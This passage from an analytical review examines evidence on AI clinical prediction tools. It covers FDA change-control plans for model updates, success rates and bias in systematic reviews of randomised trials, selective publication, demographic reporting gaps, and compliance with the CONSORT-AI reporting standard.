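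Before releasing an update, the manufacturer should test it on data kept separate from training and compare it with both the original device and the latest version. If updates were compared only with the latest version, and each were allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a test. Under the plan, the manufacturer must set the pass mark in advance and withhold any update that fails, unless the cause of the failure is outside the plan.

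The guidance describes these tests in terms of the device's performance. It does not call for a randomised trial of each update, or for other evidence that patients do better with it. The original device may not have such evidence either. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. According to the medical information service epocrates, a census of 1,357 authorised AI devices linked only 34 to a registered prospective trial.

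There is a reasonable case for not requiring a trial of every update. Clinicians would otherwise spend years using outdated models, and performance tests can be enough for some updates, such as one that reduces false alarms while still flagging the same patients.

That reasoning is weaker for a tool that predicts deterioration or death, because a retrained model could match its predecessor's sensitivity and specificity while flagging many patients the predecessor would not, as the concordance figures suggest. Manufacturers could report concordance with little extra work, since they have to compare the versions anyway. If the figure were low, hospitals would know that any earlier trial result applies to only some of the patients the update will flag.

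Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Of those plans, 83% described how the manufacturer would develop and test changes, and 74% described how it would notify users. The researchers could not identify what was deterring other manufacturers.

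Nercessian and colleagues present BRIDGE as a complement to these plans. A plan describes what will change and how the manufacturer will check it, and BRIDGE would determine how many new patients the check requires. But the FDA's guidance does not require that kind of check, and most manufacturers have no earlier trial whose data they could reuse.

The rules are still developing. The FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes a new international document to help other regulators introduce similar plans. Some tools will remain outside these rules because US law exempts certain decision-support software if clinicians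 can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

Congress has also told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Monitoring could detect a failing update sooner than a trial would. But an alert can look like a false alarm if it prompts treatment that prevents the predicted event, so after each update hospitals would have to keep scoring a randomly chosen group of patients without showing clinicians the scores.

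## What reviews of the completed trials have found

In systematic reviews of medical AI, which summarise every trial that meets preset criteria, between 60% and 80% of published trials report a benefit. But most of those trials measured an early step between the tool's score and the patient's outcome, and the reviews combine prediction tools with other kinds of software.

### How many trials report a benefit

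Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, found 65 trials of prediction tools published between 2010 and October 2020. Of these, 40 (62%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. More than half of the trials tested traditional statistical models. Tools built with machine learning or deep learning succeeded more often than traditional models, but the advantage shrank or disappeared in the 17 trials at low risk of bias, which were too few to rule out an advantage.

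*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) left out traditional models and covered 86 trials published from January 2018 to November 2023. In 65 of them the AI group did significantly better, and another five met a non-inferiority margin, for a success rate of 81%. However, 37 of the 86 trials were in gastroenterology, where most tested software that helps doctors spot abnormalities on live endoscopy video, so the success rate doesn't mean that prediction tools had improved since 2020.

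Two broad reviews appeared in 2026. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues) examined clinical and organisational outcomes across medicine. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues) covered heart disease and stroke.

| Review | Search ended | Trials | Reported a benefit | Low risk of bias |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
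| Zhou and colleagues | October 2020 | 65 | 62% | 26% |
| Han and colleagues | November 2023 | 86 | 81% | Not assessed |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | January 2026 | 54 | 74% | 30% |
| Ong and colleagues | April 2026 | 31 | 71% | 23% |

The reviews count many of the same trials, which weakens the support that Ceccarelli and colleagues draw from the similarity between their success rate and earlier ones. EAGLE, the primary-care trial of ECG flags, is in both of the 2026 reviews and in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022), which found that 30 of 39 trials (77%) favoured AI.

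Reviewers judge the risk of bias with a checklist that covers randomisation, departures from the planned care, missing data, outcome measurement and selective reporting. Many trials are rated lower because the clinicians knew who had the tool. This is a harsh standard for a prediction tool, which can only work if clinicians see its output. Reviewers also apply the checklist differently. Ceccarelli and colleagues had "some concerns" about EAGLE, while Ong and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias.

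### From tests ordered to patient outcomes

A tool may give clinicians new information without changing how they act. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe a trial with 5,071 surgical patients in which clinicians predicted deaths about equally well with a machine-learning forecast (AUC 0.79) and without it (0.78). In another, software found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records, but clinicians accepted only 22% of its alerts, and measures of the quality of care did not improve. In a third, a tool cut the time doctors spent reviewing the charts of children with asthma from 11.3 to 3.5 minutes, but asthma attacks did not change significantly.

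Ceccarelli and colleagues suggest that tools succeed when they are part of the normal workflow and fail when they interrupt it with alerts. They acknowledge that they noticed this pattern only after comparing the trials. The pattern also depends on how they classify the tools. For example, they count the tool that prompted serious-illness conversations with cancer patients as part of the workflow, although it worked by email and text message. The Taiwanese alert for risk of death was also a message, sent to smartphones, and fewer deaths followed its use.

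More evidence is available on tests and diagnoses, especially for ECGs. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pools EAGLE, the Taiwanese inpatient trial and a Nigerian trial in 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women. Ong and colleagues pool the same three with TRICORDER, the trial of AI stethoscopes in general practice, and also combine trials for other outcomes. The pooled results are:

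| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Risk ratio (interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart ultrasound | 2 | 36,272 | 1.02 (0.96 to 1.09) |
| New low ejection fraction, AI-read ECGs | 3 | 37,467 | 1.36 (1.12 to 1.64) |
| New heart failure or low ejection fraction, with TRICORDER | 4 | 1,590,642 | 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14) |
| New atrial fibrillation | 2 | 2,373 | 1.27 (0.49 to 3.28) |
| Major cardiovascular events | 3 | 23,218 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96) |

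The first two rows suggest that AI-read ECGs help doctors find more weak hearts without ordering many more scans. But most patients in these trials were never flagged, so it is hard to tell from an average across all patients how doctors respond to a flag. Among flagged patients, doctors ordered more scans in EAGLE and fewer in the Taiwanese trial.

The evidence on how ECG alerts affect diagnoses is fairly consistent, with all three trials finding effects in the same direction despite very different populations. The Nigerian result is hard to interpret because every woman in the AI group had an ultrasound, which could have found extra cases without AI. That trial is small, though, so leaving it out would change little.

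Adding TRICORDER makes the average almost meaningless. Ong and colleagues estimate that 90% of the variation between the four results reflects real differences rather than chance. In the ECG trials, the software read an ECG from nearly every patient in the AI group. TRICORDER counted diagnoses among everyone registered with a practice, but doctors examined very few of them with the device. The paper's summary table also mislabels the three-trial ratio of 1.36 as the result for all four.

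For the three ECG trials alone, Ong and colleagues also calculate a ratio of 1.36, but their interval runs from 1.00 to 1.85, so they don't count the increase as significant. The disagreement comes from the statistical method. Three trials are too few to estimate reliably how much the true effect varies from place to place, so Ong and colleagues extend the interval 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. With two trials the multiplier is 12.7, which helps explain the very wide interval for atrial fibrillation.

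Evidence is scarcest for patient outcomes. Only three of the 31 cardiovascular trials had death, a new vascular event or the return of disease as their main outcome. All three reported a benefit, but only the Taiwanese mortality trial tested a tool that flags patients by risk. One of the others tested software that guided surgeons or cardiologists during a procedure for atrial fibrillation, and the other tested a decision-support system for stroke care.

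The 26% reduction in major cardiovascular events also provides little evidence about prediction tools. More than 90% of the patients were in the stroke trial, and the other two trials tested software that uses CT scans to estimate how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. The pooled result is no longer significant if any one of the three trials is left out.

Outside cardiology, Ceccarelli and colleagues include a pneumonia trial in which the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support, but they rate the trial at high risk of bias. In primary care, *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* found only six randomised trials, covering several diseases, and rated all six as raising some concerns about bias.

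In the trial of a text-generating assistant with more than 9,600 patients in Kenya, better decisions similarly did not lead to significantly better outcomes. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, an independent panel rated treatment plans as better with the assistant, but treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant.

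### Why a high success rate can mislead

A success rate counts successful trials regardless of what they measured. In Han and colleagues' review, 46 of the 86 trials had a main outcome related to diagnosis, such as the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp. Han and colleagues also cite an analysis of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors detect more polyps but not significantly more advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer. Lam and colleagues report that 21 of the 30 successful trials in their review improved "clinically relevant" outcomes, but their definition includes further diagnostic tests.

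Most trials are also too small to detect changes in rare outcomes. The median trial in Han and colleagues' review had 359 patients. With two equal groups, that is enough for 80% power to detect a rise in diagnoses from 20% to 33%. Detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4% with the same power would take about 13,500 patients. Small trials that find a significant benefit usually overestimate it, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

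Many of the trials took place where the tool was likely to do well. About 63% of those in Han and colleagues' review ran at a single site, which may have had unusually committed staff or supplied the data used to build the model. Companies developed 55% of the models in that review and 68% of those in the cardiovascular trials. These figures don't show how often developers tested their own products, because a company's model can still be tested independently. But in gastroenterology, four groups, three of them companies, accounted for 24 of the 37 trials. Han and colleagues call for comparing trials run where a model was developed with trials run elsewhere, which would help show how well the results carry over to other sites.

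Trials that find no benefit may never be published. Han and colleagues cite a search of the US trial registry that found 627 trials of AI technology but readily identifiable publications for only nine. This exaggerates the problem, because many of the trials were still running. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* considers only completed trials. Of 136 AI trials that finished before 2021, 41 (30%) had results disclosed within three years, compared with 61% of cancer trials within two years. A later correction revised some of the paper's other disclosure rates (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*), so the 30% may not be exact.

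Selective publication on this scale could produce a high success rate by itself. Suppose investigators complete 100 trials and half find a benefit. If they publish 24 of the successful trials and six of the others, 80% of the published trials report a benefit. No one knows whether investigators are this selective, since a trial may also go unpublished because funding ran out or the software became obsolete.

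Investigators can present a null result as a success, even in a published trial. In Han and colleagues' review, 16 trials missed their main goal, and eight of those reported a significant improvement on a secondary outcome. If investigators test enough outcomes, some will improve by chance.

Finally, a success rate for "AI" combines products that have little in common. Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed 54 trials, of which 22 tested chatbots, coaching apps and similar software, and 19 of those 22 reported a benefit. Another 15 tested what they call predictive or decision-support AI, a group that includes a tutor for trainee surgeons and a digital treatment for workers with chronic back pain. They give a success rate of 73% for this group, but the individual results they list add up to 16 trials, and they refer to 14 in their discussion.

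The 62% reported by Zhou and colleagues is the closest figure to a success rate for prediction tools. However, more than half of the trials they reviewed tested traditional models, and all the deep-learning tools were for diagnosis, mostly during endoscopy.

### Different patients and different hospitals

A model can be less accurate for groups who were rare in its training data, and clinicians may respond differently to its flags for different patients. Trials can detect such problems only if investigators record who took part. Nearly all of them report participants' sex, but far fewer report race or ethnicity:

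| Review | Trials | Reported sex | Reported race or ethnicity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lam and colleagues | 39 | – | 7 (18%) |
| Han and colleagues | 86 | 83 (97%) | 22 (26%) |
| Ong and colleagues | 31 | 28 (90%) | 11 (35%) |

These figures count trials that describe their participants, not trials that report whether the tool worked equally well for each demographic group. Few trials are large enough to test that reliably. EAGLE is one of the largest, but 94% of its participants were White. At the trial's average rate, the remaining 1,300 or so would have had about 24 new diagnoses across both trial arms, far too few to show whether the alerts helped them. Combining individual patients' records from several trials could give a better answer.

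None of the 13 Asian trials in the cardiovascular review reported ethnicity. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the populations studied being relatively homogeneous. That may justify not comparing ethnic groups within Taiwan, but a hospital in Brazil or South Africa still has to decide whether the result applies to its patients. Fewer than a quarter of the cardiovascular trials took place in low- or middle-income countries.

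Results can also differ between hospitals. In the first trial of kidney-injury alerts, deaths were more common with alerts than without them at the two non-teaching hospitals, but not overall. Investigators can detect such a difference only if they run a trial at several sites and report each site's results. Even then, a gap between a few hospitals may be due to chance.

A hospital also needs to know how many cases its own doctors already find. In the pooled ECG trials, doctors using the tool found 36% more weak hearts, or one extra case for about every 204 patients screened. If usual care at another clinic finds only 4 cases per 1,000 patients, the same increase means one extra case for about every 700. The percentage may also change, because a tool adds less where doctors miss few cases.

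Before buying a tool, a hospital can run it on its own patients for a few months without showing clinicians the scores. The hospital then learns how many patients the tool flags, how many of them already have a diagnosis and whether it has the capacity to scan the rest. But only a trial can show how its clinicians would respond to the flags and whether patients would benefit.

### What trials report about the software

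Even a hospital with very similar patients can't rely on a trial if it doesn't know what software the investigators tested. CONSORT, the general reporting standard for trials, was not written with software in mind. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items in an extension called CONSORT-AI. They drew up 29 candidates and surveyed 103 people, including clinicians, computer scientists, regulators and patients. Then 31 of those people met to vote on the items, each of which needed 80% support to be included.

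Under the additions, investigators should state which version of the model they used, what input data it accepted and how they handled poor or missing inputs. The ECG software tested by Carter and colleagues, for example, rejected about one recording in eight. If a trial leaves out patients with unreadable recordings, its result doesn't apply to them, and the tool will flag a smaller share of patients in practice than the trial suggests. Investigators should also explain how clinicians used the output, and analyse the model's errors. An error analysis might show that most false alarms come from one type of ECG machine, which a hospital could then check or exclude.

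Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials published in the two years after the standard appeared. The median trial complied with 12 of the 14 items, but the gaps were in some of the most useful ones:

| Item | Trials that complied |
|---|---:|
| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% |
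| Analysis of errors, or a reason for not doing one | 77% |
| Which input data the tool accepted | 74% |
| How investigators handled poor or missing inputs | 63% |
| Whether others can get access to the tool or its code | 42% |
| Version of the model | 20% |

Martindale and colleagues counted items that did not apply to a trial as met, which raises these percentages. Ong and colleagues found a lower median of 57% in the cardiovascular trials, none of which reported all 14 items. Stricter marking may explain part of the gap. For example, Martindale and colleagues did not require the abstract to name the type of model, whereas Ong and colleagues list this omission among the most common failings.

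The missing version number is the most serious gap for prediction tools, because an updated model may flag many patients the previous version did not. Without the number, hospitals can't tell whether the product on sale is the one tested in the trial, and reviewers can't tell whether two trials tested the same model. Ong and colleagues also note that none of the cardiovascular trials addressed how models lose accuracy over time.

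Many investigators may not know about the standard. Martindale and colleagues checked 65 trials and found that only 10 reported using it. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, two required it and one recommended it. A trial can follow all 14 items without reporting results by ethnicity, sex or hospital, and it can describe its software in full but still be too small or measure the wrong outcome.
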